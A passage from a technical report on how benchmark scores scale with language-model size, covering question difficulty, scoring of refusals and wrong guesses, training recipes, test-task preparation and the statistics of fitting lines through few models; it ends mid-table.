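| All | | 15.9 | 24 | 39 | 57 | 69 |

The overall slope is the average of the seven tier slopes. With the same models and the same kind of knowledge, a test made only of tiers 3 to 5 would have a slope of 26.5, and one made only of tiers 1, 6 and 7 a slope of 5.7. A steep slope may therefore mean only that the questions are the right difficulty for the models in the sample.

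The scores in the table also support Li's explanation that the straight line is an average of shifted S-curves. Tier 2 scores rise mostly between 1 and 8 billion parameters, tier 4 scores between 8 and 70 billion, and tier 5 scores above 70 billion. From each model to the next larger one, the score on a single tier rises by 0 to 45 points, while the overall score rises by 16, 18 and 12 points.

Some of this regularity comes from the way Li built the test. Li assigned questions to tiers by trying them on six models of increasing capability, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a less capable model answered them correctly and a more capable one did not. Both steps favour questions that larger models score higher on, and they spread the gains across the range of sizes. A benchmark built without such a filter might not give such a straight line.

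Instead of averaging, one can fit a latent-variable model of the kind described above, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) does. If it fits the data, its estimate of ability doesn't depend on how many easy or hard questions the test contains. The paper also describes another case in which an average has a different shape from its parts. As a model makes more attempts at one question, its chance of at least one success approaches certainty exponentially, but the average chance over a whole benchmark rises more slowly, following a power law, because a few questions are extremely hard.

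### Refusals and wrong guesses

A model that doesn't know an answer may admit it or guess. Many tests give one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and λ points for a wrong answer, where λ is zero or negative:

score = share right + λ × share wrong

Li sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. In Li's data, right answers rise by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in model size, and wrong answers fall by about 13.6 points. A one-point penalty therefore gives a slope of 29.5 and an R² of 0.83, and a two-point penalty gives a slope of 43.2 and an R² of 0.72, compared with an R² of 0.91 without a penalty. These results assume that the score on a tier can fall below zero. If tier scores have a floor at zero, the slope stays near 16. The use of this floor has caused a dispute over size estimates.

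Penalizing wrong answers lowers R² because the score then also depends on the model's willingness to guess, which depends heavily on tuning. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time. Llama was wrong on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, their scores would be +9 and −20.

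Several studies find no steady relation between size and the willingness to admit ignorance:

- *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave models retrieved documents along with each question. Across 20 open-weight models, accuracy rose with total parameters (rank correlation 0.60), but correct abstention had no significant relation to size (0.21, p = 0.37).
- *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also found that accuracy rises with size, but that size alone doesn't predict an index that penalises wrong answers.
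- *PhantomBench* (2026) asked about concepts that don't exist. Larger Qwen3 models generally invented less up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model invented substantially more.

Scoring without a penalty has the opposite problem, because a refusal then counts the same as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, that gap corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference. But on tier 5, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%. The detailed results don't support Li's description of 3.7 Sonnet as bluffing where Sonnet 4 refuses, because 3.7 Sonnet was right on 77% of the tier 5 questions and wrong on 8%.

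Li's results with thinking mode, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, suggest that Sonnet 4 had stored some of the answers it declined to give, which refusals alone can't show. With thinking on, its tier 5 score rose from 15% to 34%, while wrong answers rose only from 1% to 2%. Claude Opus 4.1's score on that tier rose from 25% to 71%, and its wrong answers rose from 1% to 6%. Thinking adds no parameters and the models had no search tool, so they must already have stored many of the facts they had declined to give.

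Researchers can reduce the problem by asking every model for its best guess, although some guesses will be right by luck. Whichever rule they use, they should publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, so that others can apply a different λ.

### Thinking mode, prompts and precision

Thinking mode makes little difference to recall on average. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found a mean gain of 2.3 points. The gains were largest on tiers 3 and 4, and there was no gain on tier 7. In a regression on 100 open-weight models, controlling for thinking mode lowered the slope only from 14.5 to 14.2.

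For a single model, however, the thinking setting can determine whether the score falls above or below the line. Li's line gives a score of about 75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The model scored 60.1% without thinking and 77.3% with it, so its residual was either −15 or +2 points. With thinking, its refusals on tier 5 fell from about 64% to 4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower overall with thinking, mainly because it refused more.

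*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why thinking has limited value on such tasks. Extra computation can't raise the share of correct answers above a limit set by the information the model already has. Once a model reaches that limit, every additional question it attempts adds a wrong answer, because the share of wrong answers equals the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly.

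The prompt can favour small or large models. Hakim selected the 115 problems, 7.7% of the total, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with 70 billion or more, and retested seven models on them. With ordinary prompts, the three small models averaged 84.4% and the four large ones 40.2%. When the prompt asked for brief answers, the large models gained 26.3 percentage points and the small ones lost 3.1, and the large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems in this set.

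Hakim concludes that long-winded answers hide what large models can do. But Hakim selected problems on which large models had done badly, so some improvement was likely by chance under any new prompt. Even if the whole gain is real, it adds only about 2 points to the large models' score on the full set of 1,485 problems (26.3 × 0.077).

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA. They did not use chat templates, which are the markers that developers place around the user's and the model's turns during instruction tuning. In this test, instruction tuning raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B, so the trend between these two sizes was steeper for the tuned models than for the base models. A larger model could also score lower than a smaller one in the same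 family. The base version of Qwen2.5 scored 74.5% at 32 billion parameters and 54.0% at 72 billion.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that a large model fits on smaller hardware. The parameter count stays the same, but the model may lose accuracy. If researchers quantise only their largest models, any loss lowers the fitted slope. For example, with models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and a true slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in size, a 3-point loss on the largest model reduces the fitted slope to 10.5. Running one of the smaller models at both precisions on the same test gives a rough estimate of the loss, though the loss may differ for larger models.

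### Choices to fix in advance

Researchers who try several of these options and keep the one with the highest R² will make the relation look tighter than it is. They should settle the following before they see the scores, and report them with the fit:

- the size measure, with both total and active parameters for every mixture-of-experts model
- the chance level, and whether the line goes through percentages, logits or log errors
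- the mix of questions, with a separate slope for each level of difficulty
- the points for refusals, wrong answers and answers that the grading program can't read
- the prompt, chat template, thinking mode, answer length and numerical precision, which should be the same at every size

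## Training recipes that change along with model size

A size ladder is a set of models from one family, arranged from smallest to largest. Developers also change the training recipe (everything besides size that shapes a model) along the ladder, which means that comparing its models doesn't isolate the effect of size. Google DeepMind trained the smallest Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the largest on 14 trillion, so a score that rises between them reflects more text as well as more parameters.

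### What changes from one size to the next

The table compares four model families. Its sources are the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes Llama 3.1, and Meta's model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In pruning, developers remove parameters from a trained model to make a smaller one. The last column compares each family's slope with what it would probably be if every size had the same training recipe.

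| Family | Training tokens | What small models get from larger ones | Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | Likely effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion, rising with size | Distillation at every size | Distillation from a large tuned model, then reinforcement learning, at every size | Steeper, because of the tokens |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 235B | About 36 trillion at every size | Distillation from the 32B and 235B models after pretraining | Four stages, two of them reinforcement learning, for the 32B and 235B models only | Flatter |
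| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | About 15 trillion | Help from the 405B model after pretraining | Several rounds of tuning | Flatter |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Up to 9 trillion | Pruning, then distillation from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Several rounds, similar to Llama 3.1 | Unclear when joined to Llama 3.1: distillation flattens the line, fewer tokens steepen it |

To see how extra text steepens a line, suppose that the score depends on both size and D, the number of training tokens:

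score = constant + b × log10(N) + c × log10(D)

If log10(D) rises by d with each tenfold increase in size, a line fitted over size alone has a slope of b + c × d. For the four Gemma 3 models, d is about 0.64, which means that a model ten times larger gets about 4.3 times as many tokens. If the hypothetical slope of 12 used above came from such a family, and a tenfold increase in tokens added 5 points, tokens would account for 3.2 points of the slope and size for 8.8. Adding tokens to the regression would hardly help separate the two effects, because there are only four models and their sizes and token counts correlate at r = 0.98 on logarithmic scales.

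Larger models aren't always trained on more tokens. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists token counts for 56 base models. The three Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens each. In the Qwen2 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models were trained on 7 trillion each. The smallest model's extra data would flatten a line fitted to benchmark scores against model size.

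The smallest Gemma 3 model differs from the others in more than its training text. It has no vision encoder (the part that processes images), and it can process 32,000 tokens at once instead of 128,000. About 30% of its parameters are embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, compared with about 5% in the 27B model. The largest model is 37 times the size of the smallest without embeddings and the vision encoder, and 27 times with them.

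Qwen3's developers trained the five smaller dense models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by distillation and the 32-billion-parameter model with a four-stage method. They found that distillation gave small models better results than the four-stage method, for a tenth of the computing time. If distillation added 5 points to each of the five smaller models, the slope through all six would fall by about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in size, but the slope through only those five would not change. The difference in recipe can't explain the 97-point rise in Xin's box task, described above, because the tuned Qwen3 models in that task had no more than 14 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 results on the same task are harder to attribute to size, because the 12B model had six times as much training text as the 1B model.

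The change in training recipe also affects comparisons between models of similar size. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B have similar total parameter counts, but the first was trained by distillation and the second went through all four stages of post-training. A difference between their scores may therefore come from post-training as well as from the mixture-of-experts design.

A Llama ladder that starts at 1 billion parameters has to combine two releases, because Llama 3.1 starts at 8 billion. The 1B and 3B models are pruned, and a comparison in *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) suggests that pruning lets a small model benefit from training that a larger one received. A pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about as well as TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Pruning and further training used only about 50 billion tokens, though the larger model it came from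 had already trained on 2 trillion. This is a single comparison, and the pruned model is 18% larger than TinyLlama.

### Distillation can affect recall and reasoning differently

A difference in recipe can raise scores on some tests and lower them on others. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models with and without distillation from teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued for another 60 billion, a stage called mid-training.

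Moderate distillation generally improved both reasoning and factual recall in students trained from scratch. In mid-training, it still improved reasoning, but recall was lower than that of a model trained normally on the same text. Both experiments used the same data, so He and colleagues attribute the change to what the student already knew.

They traced the effect to the teacher's confidence. They sorted questions into five groups by the teacher's uncertainty about the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the group where it was least certain. The teacher therefore gave vague guidance on most of the facts left to learn in mid-training. For the most uncertain group, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training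 did.

Training recipes that change with model size can distort the comparison between recall and reasoning slopes. Suppose a developer distils only the small models in a family, during mid-training. Compared with ordinary training, this raises the small models' reasoning scores and lowers their recall scores, which flattens the reasoning line and steepens the recall line. A researcher could then conclude that size mainly adds knowledge, when part of the difference between the slopes came from the recipe.

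He and colleagues trained students of only one size in these experiments, so they did not measure this effect on a slope. The four families above also don't match their set-up exactly. Gemma 3 uses distillation at every size, and Qwen3 uses it after pretraining. Llama 3.2 may be the closest case, because its developers used distillation to train pruned models, which had presumably kept some of what the larger model had learned.

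### Training on the test task

Developers also differ in how much they prepare their models for the types of questions used in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, meaning any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training, even without the test questions themselves. A developer can mix instructions and question-and-answer text into the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it confounds comparisons between models.

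Preparation for a benchmark can also change a slope within one model family. In an experiment for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the developers added the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of pretraining. The 8B model's scores on separate questions improved by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively, but the 405B model's scores hardly improved. If the 24.0% means percentage points, this would lower the GSM8K slope between the two sizes by about 14 points per tenfold increase in model size. The developers concluded that the large model reasons well enough not to need such examples. It may also have had little room to improve on GSM8K, since the finished, tuned version scores 96.8%. The developers left these training questions out of the released models.

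To measure the effect across developers, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to describe such preparation around then, and fitted

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

C is pretraining compute, and c is the point on the log scale at which scores start to rise above chance. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, or about 7 and 19 percentage points.

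They then gave every model the same additional training before testing it again, using about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap on MMLU changed from 0.073 to −0.005, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gap on GSM8K shrank to about the same size. Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, as expected if the newer ones were already prepared for the benchmarks. The fit also improved, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU.

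Three further experiments support their explanation:

- They trained only some of the older models on the task data. This produced gaps of 0.086 on MMLU and 0.223 on GSM8K between older models with and without the training, and giving all of them more of the same training removed the gaps.
- They tested two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), in two formats. When the models saw only the question and the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, newer models had no significant advantage. When the same questions listed the options under letters, the advantage was 0.120 and 0.114.
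- They removed the lettered options from MMLU, and the advantage of newer models fell to an insignificant 0.008.

MMLU requires the same facts in both formats, so the newer models' advantage came mainly from handling lettered options better. A trend line through ordinary MMLU scores may therefore reflect this skill as well as knowledge.

Extra training also affects the shape of the trend. Without it, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After extra training on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about the compute of Pythia 410M. A straight line over log compute also fit the scores better, with R² increasing from 0.63 to 0.95. A flat stretch among the smallest models may therefore mean that they can't handle the format, rather than that they know nothing about the subject.

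The findings are similar for instruction-tuned models, which most trend lines use. Across 36 of them, the gap fell from 0.063 to 0.001 on MMLU and from 0.154 to 0.027 on GSM8K. The adjustment worked less well on harder tests. Among the base models, it reduced the gap only from 0.036 to 0.024 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.016 to 0.013 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas the extra training mostly used four. When the MMLU-Pro questions were cut to four options, the gap fell from 0.049 to 0.016 and was no longer significant. This suggests that the extra training has to resemble the test closely for the adjustment to work, though some of the remaining gap could be a real improvement.

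The gap disappears at equal compute, but it may remain at equal size. After the adjustment, a newer model can still score higher than an older one of the same size because it trained on more text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, so their compute is similar. On a plot of score against model size, the two models would appear at about the same height but almost a factor of ten apart in size. This can happen without any test preparation.

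### The same preparation on 24 benchmarks

In a follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extended the adjustment to a much larger set of 24 benchmarks. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

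The benchmarks agreed more closely on the order of the models after the extra training. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.51 over all pairs of benchmarks for the models as released and 0.74 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before and 87% after. Agreement improved for 95% of benchmark pairs.

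A model's score before the extra training can be a misleading measure of what it knows. On Natural Questions Open, where models answer factual questions without documents, Qwen1.5-14B as released ranked 50th of 61, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After the extra training, it ranked 16th. The training questions may have taught it a few relevant facts, but such a large jump suggests that it already knew many answers and had failed to give them in the expected form.

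Zhang and colleagues also looked for the single weighted combination of the 24 scores that captures most of the variation between models. It accounted for 69% of the variation before the extra training and 85% after, and 93% among Qwen models alone. The combination closely follows pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation in the original scores reflects how much each model had been trained on each kind of task.

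Giving every model the same extra training therefore makes the trend cleaner, but no easier to attribute to knowledge. The benchmarks include grammar judgements, mathematics and factual questions, yet after the extra training, models rank in much the same order on all of them. Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of sizes, since a model with 70 million parameters will do badly on almost everything. Training on a benchmark's own questions can also teach the skill being tested, so the new score measures how well a model does after practice. The original score is still needed to judge what a released model can do.

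### Mixing generations

When a sample includes several generations of models, release date can also change with size. Li estimated the effect of release date by regressing developers' published scores for open-weight models on size and release date in months. The table gives the change in score per month at fixed size. The last column multiplies this change by six to show how much steeper a line over size alone would be if models were on average six months newer for every tenfold increase in size.

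| Test | Models | Points per month at fixed size | Points added to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 11.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 4.9 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

On GPQA Diamond, such a sample would have a slope of almost 12 points even if size made no difference. On SimpleQA, mixing generations would hardly change the slope. The bias usually makes the line steeper, because larger models in these samples tend to be newer, as Li notes. If a sample combined old large models with new small ones, the line would be too flat.

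The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* shows a similar pattern in the tuned 27B models of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. From the older model to the newer one, scores rose from 55.6% to 89.0% on MATH, from 56.9% to 67.5% on MMLU-Pro and from 34.3% to 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, but only from 9.2% to 10.0% on SimpleQA. The developers credit the new tuning recipe with much of the improvement in mathematics.

The SimpleQA estimate is weaker evidence than the others because it is based on ten models. Small open-weight models also score so low on this test that it may not detect modest gains in knowledge. Li's own factual questions provide stronger evidence. The Densing Law predicts that the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months. At that rate, scores on Li's questions would rise by about 1.3 points a month at fixed model size, but the measured rise, reported above, is a tenth of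 that.

A large date effect suggests that a test depends on something besides stored facts, but it doesn't show whether the cause is better reasoning, more practice with the format or the use of thinking mode. MMLU scores rose by 0.58 points a month at fixed size. Practice with lettered options could account for part of this rise, as the format experiments above show, and so could longer training on more text.

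### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Pythia, for example, has eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, but they are old and weak. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that without extra training, all of them scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so a line fitted to their scores would be flat. After the extra training, Pythia followed about the same trend over compute as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. A new suite with larger models would avoid this problem, but few research groups could pay for it.

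It takes fewer resources to tune existing base models in the same way. The simplest method uses general instructions and conversations, so that every model learns to answer questions without training for one particular test. This removes differences between the developers' own tuning methods, but not differences that arose earlier. He and colleagues applied one tuning procedure to all their mid-trained models. With the larger teachers, distillation's disadvantage in recall shrank or reversed, partly because the undistilled models lost more of their recall during tuning. Distillation's advantage in reasoning remained.

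Task-specific tuning goes further but takes more compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours tuning their models, 25 times as much as they spent testing them. A new benchmark may also have no suitable training questions. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions, then dropped six of these because of problems such as tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models.

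Models tuned on the same data may still be trained with different settings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) ten times lower for models with more than 10 billion parameters. They also had to lower it for several smaller models whose scores had fallen after tuning. The learning rate therefore changed with model size, which is the kind of difference that common tuning is meant to remove. To check its effect, they chose the best learning rate for each newer model, and the gap on MMLU moved only from −0.005 to 0.005. A slope estimated from models tuned this way needs a similar check for small and large models.

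Researchers who can't tune models themselves can test the base and tuned version of each model. The two have the same size and pretraining, so the difference between their scores comes from tuning. With the same sizes in both sets,

slope of tuned models − slope of base models = slope of the gain from tuning

If tuning raises scores by 2 points at 1 billion parameters, 5 at 10 billion and 8 at 100 billion, it adds 3 points per tenfold increase in parameters to the slope. Tuning can also lower scores. On Natural Questions Open, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base version of Qwen2.5-14B second and the tuned version 24th. After both had the extra training, they ranked second and third, so most of the original gap probably didn't come from lost knowledge.

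Testing both the base and tuned versions of each model doubles the number of runs and requires a format that base models can handle. Base models are also sometimes trained on tuning data. Qwen3's developers generated textbooks, instructions and question-and-answer text for pretraining, so some of the apparent effect of size in its base models may come from this data.

Adding release date to the regression requires a sample in which both small and large models came out at various dates. If size and date correlate at r, the uncertainty of the slope grows by a factor of about 1 ÷ √(1 − r²), which is 1.67 at r = 0.8. The date is also only a proxy for changes in the recipe, and two models released in the same month can have very different recipes. Within a family released all at once, adding the date has no effect because it is the same for every model.

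For a single family, the simplest remedy is to fit the line only to models that share a training recipe. In Qwen3, these are the five dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which had the same number of training tokens and the same kind of tuning. The fit then covers a shorter range of sizes and has one fewer point.

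## What a line through a handful of models can show

Most model families come in fewer than ten sizes, and keeping only the models that share a training recipe can leave four or five. A line through so few points can fit closely while its slope remains uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### A worked example

Family A is an invented size ladder of five models with the same training recipe at every size.

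| Size in billions of parameters | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log10(N) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Score | 30 | 41 | 44 | 57 | 58 |
| Score on the trend line | 31.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
| Residual | −1.6 | +2.2 | −2.0 | +3.8 | −2.4 |

Let x stand for log10(N), x̄ for its mean (here 1), and Sxx for the sum of the squared differences between each x and x̄ (here 2.5). Least squares gives

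slope = sum of (x − x̄) × (score − mean score) ÷ Sxx = 36 ÷ 2.5 = 14.4

The line is 31.6 + 14.4 × log10(N). The squared residuals add up to 31.6, and the squared differences between the scores and their mean add up to 550, so R² is 1 − 31.6 ÷ 550 = 0.94.

The residual standard deviation, s, measures how far models typically fall from the line:

s = √(sum of squared residuals ÷ (n − 2)) = √(31.6 ÷ 3) = 3.25

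Here n is the number of models. The divisor, n − 2, is the number of degrees of freedom. It is 3 because the fit has already used the five scores to choose two numbers, the intercept and the slope. The standard error of the slope, which measures how much the slope would vary between samples of models, is

standard error = s ÷ √Sxx = 3.25 ÷ 1.58 = 2.05

The 95% interval for the slope is

slope ± t × standard error = 14.4 ± 3.18 × 2.05, or 7.9 to 20.9

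The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution. It is close to 1.96 in large samples but rises to 3.18 with three degrees of freedom, because five points give only a rough estimate of s. The true scatter in Family A could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.1 points. Using 1.96 would give an interval of 10.4 to 18.4, which is 38% too narrow.

The data are good evidence that scores rise with size in this family. If the true slope were zero, a slope at least this far from zero would come up about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). But the interval for the rise is wide, from 8 to 21 points per tenfold increase in size, and it doesn't show whether knowledge, reasoning or something else causes the rise.

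A prediction interval gives the range in which the score of one new model should fall. For a model whose log size is x₀, its half-width is

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² ÷ Sxx)

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. At 10 billion parameters the interval is 46.0 ± 11.3, or about 35 to 57. At 1,000 billion it is 74.8 ± 17.3, or about 58 to 92. The second interval assumes the trend stays straight up to ten times the size of the largest model. The same uncertainty affects estimates of size from a score, covered in a later section.

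Without the 1, the formula gives the uncertainty of the line itself, which is only ±4.6 points at 10 billion parameters and ±13.9 at 1,000 billion. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) computes these narrower intervals. It uses the t-distribution, as small samples require, but accounts only for the uncertainty of the fitted constants. A new model's score could easily fall outside such an interval even if the fitted curve were right.

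### Why a high R² is not enough

A line can come close to a few points by chance, and it passes exactly through any two. If scores had no relation to size at all, R² would still average 1 ÷ (n − 1), which is 0.25 for five models. The relation between R² and the uncertainty of the slope is

half-width of the interval ÷ slope = t × √((1/R² − 1) ÷ (n − 2))

The table applies this formula to a slope of 14.4 with an R² of 0.94. The last column gives the minimum R² at which a line's slope differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

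| Number of models | 95% interval for the slope | R² needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −30.8 to 59.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.6 to 25.2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 7.9 to 20.9 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 11.5 to 17.3 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 13.4 to 15.4 | 0.08 |

An R² of 0.94 is weak evidence of a trend when the line is fitted to three models and strong evidence when it is fitted to fifty. Readers can calculate the slope's confidence interval from R², the slope and the number of models, even if a paper doesn't report it.

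### The pull of the end points

The smallest and largest models have the most influence on the slope. A model's leverage, 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Sxx, is how many points the line rises at that model's size when the model's score rises by one point. In Family A, leverage is 0.6 for the two end models, 0.3 for their neighbours and 0.2 for the middle one. Adding one point to the largest model's score raises the slope by 0.4, but adding one to the middle model's score doesn't change it.

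The table shows the results of leaving out each model in turn. The last two columns compare the omitted model's score with the score that a line through the other four gives for its size.

| Model left out | Slope | 95% interval | R² | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12.8 | −0.9 to 26.5 | 0.89 | 34.0 | 30 |
| 3.2B | 15.0 | 4.8 to 25.2 | 0.95 | 37.9 | 41 |
| 10B | 14.4 | 4.5 to 24.3 | 0.95 | 46.5 | 44 |
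| 32B | 13.3 | 6.5 to 20.1 | 0.97 | 51.6 | 57 |
| 100B | 16.8 | 5.5 to 28.1 | 0.95 | 64.0 | 58 |

The 1B model has the smallest residual in the full fit, 1.6 points, but the slope is no longer significant without it. Models at either end of the size range pull the line towards themselves, so a model can have a small residual and still have a large influence on the fit. Without the 100B model, the slope rises to 16.8 and the line overestimates that model's score by 6 points.

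The table also shows how much a researcher can change the fit by choosing which model to leave out. Leaving out the 32B model gives the highest R², and leaving out the 100B model gives the steepest slope. A researcher could find a reason for either choice after seeing the scores.

The analyst can also choose the size measure. If the 100B model were a mixture of experts with 10 billion active parameters, a line over active parameters would have a slope of 18.5, an interval of 1.8 to 35.1 and an R² of 0.81. Three size measures, three score scales and the option of leaving out any one model already give 54 possible analyses. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Analyses of the same five models overlap, so the risk with ten of them would be lower, but still more than 5%. The interval for the chosen line doesn't account for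 the choice among analyses.

### Narrow size ranges and slopes that are not significant

If the five models had 5, 7, 10, 14 and 20 billion parameters, with the same slope and residuals as Family A, Sxx would fall from 2.5 to 0.225 and the standard error would rise from 2.05 to 6.84. The 95% interval would run from −7.4 to 36.2, and R² would drop to 0.60. The slope would no longer be significant, even though the effect of size would be the same.

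Fits of training loss have the same weakness. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses sets of models whose training tokens rise in proportion to model size, N. It proves a lower bound on the variance of the size coefficient that is inversely proportional to the variance of log N, so halving the spread of log N quadruples that bound.

A slope that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that size is irrelevant. If the true slope were 14.4, a study with the narrow range of sizes would detect it only about three times in ten. To argue that size makes little difference, a researcher needs an interval for the slope that lies entirely within a range too small to matter, such as −3 to +3 points per tenfold increase. With the scatter of Family A, the interval from five models is ±6.5 points, which is too wide even if the estimated slope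 is exactly zero. Three models at each of the five sizes would narrow it to about ±2.6 points, which could fit within that range.

A flat slope is even weaker evidence that capability is irrelevant. Models of similar size can differ greatly in capability, and a test that is too easy or too hard flattens the line, as described above.

### More questions or more models

A score can be off because the test happened to contain these questions and not others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test could have used. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on q questions is then

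√(p × (1 − p) ÷ q)

The simple formula for standard error gives 2.5 points for a score of 46% on 400 questions. Four times as many questions would halve it. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives.

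Part of this error comes from the choice of questions, and part comes from randomness in the model's answers, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the two parts separately for many pairs of models. When both models in a pair answered the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributed more to the error in the difference between their scores than the choice of questions did. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error from this randomness.

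On very small tests, both parts can be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. One test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

Scores also vary between training runs, and adding more questions doesn't average this variation out. If a developer trained the 10B model again from a different random starting point, the new model would score somewhat differently. A released family normally has one model per size, so nobody can tell how much chance in training raised or lowered each score.

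The few studies that repeat training runs disagree about how much results vary between runs. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed. But *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tests. On a single grammar test, the same runs differed by up to 1.6 points. Averaging over many tests may hide variation that would affect a line fitted to a single test.

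van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was generally very consistent between versions, but a few runs were outliers. An outlier is a particular problem for a short ladder, where each model carries so much of the slope.

Family A shows what each remedy can achieve. If its test had 400 questions and question errors were independent between models, those errors would account for about 5.9 of the 10.5 squared points of residual variance (s²). The remaining 4.6 would come from variation between models.

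| Design | Standard error of the slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 400 questions | 2.05 | ±6.5 |
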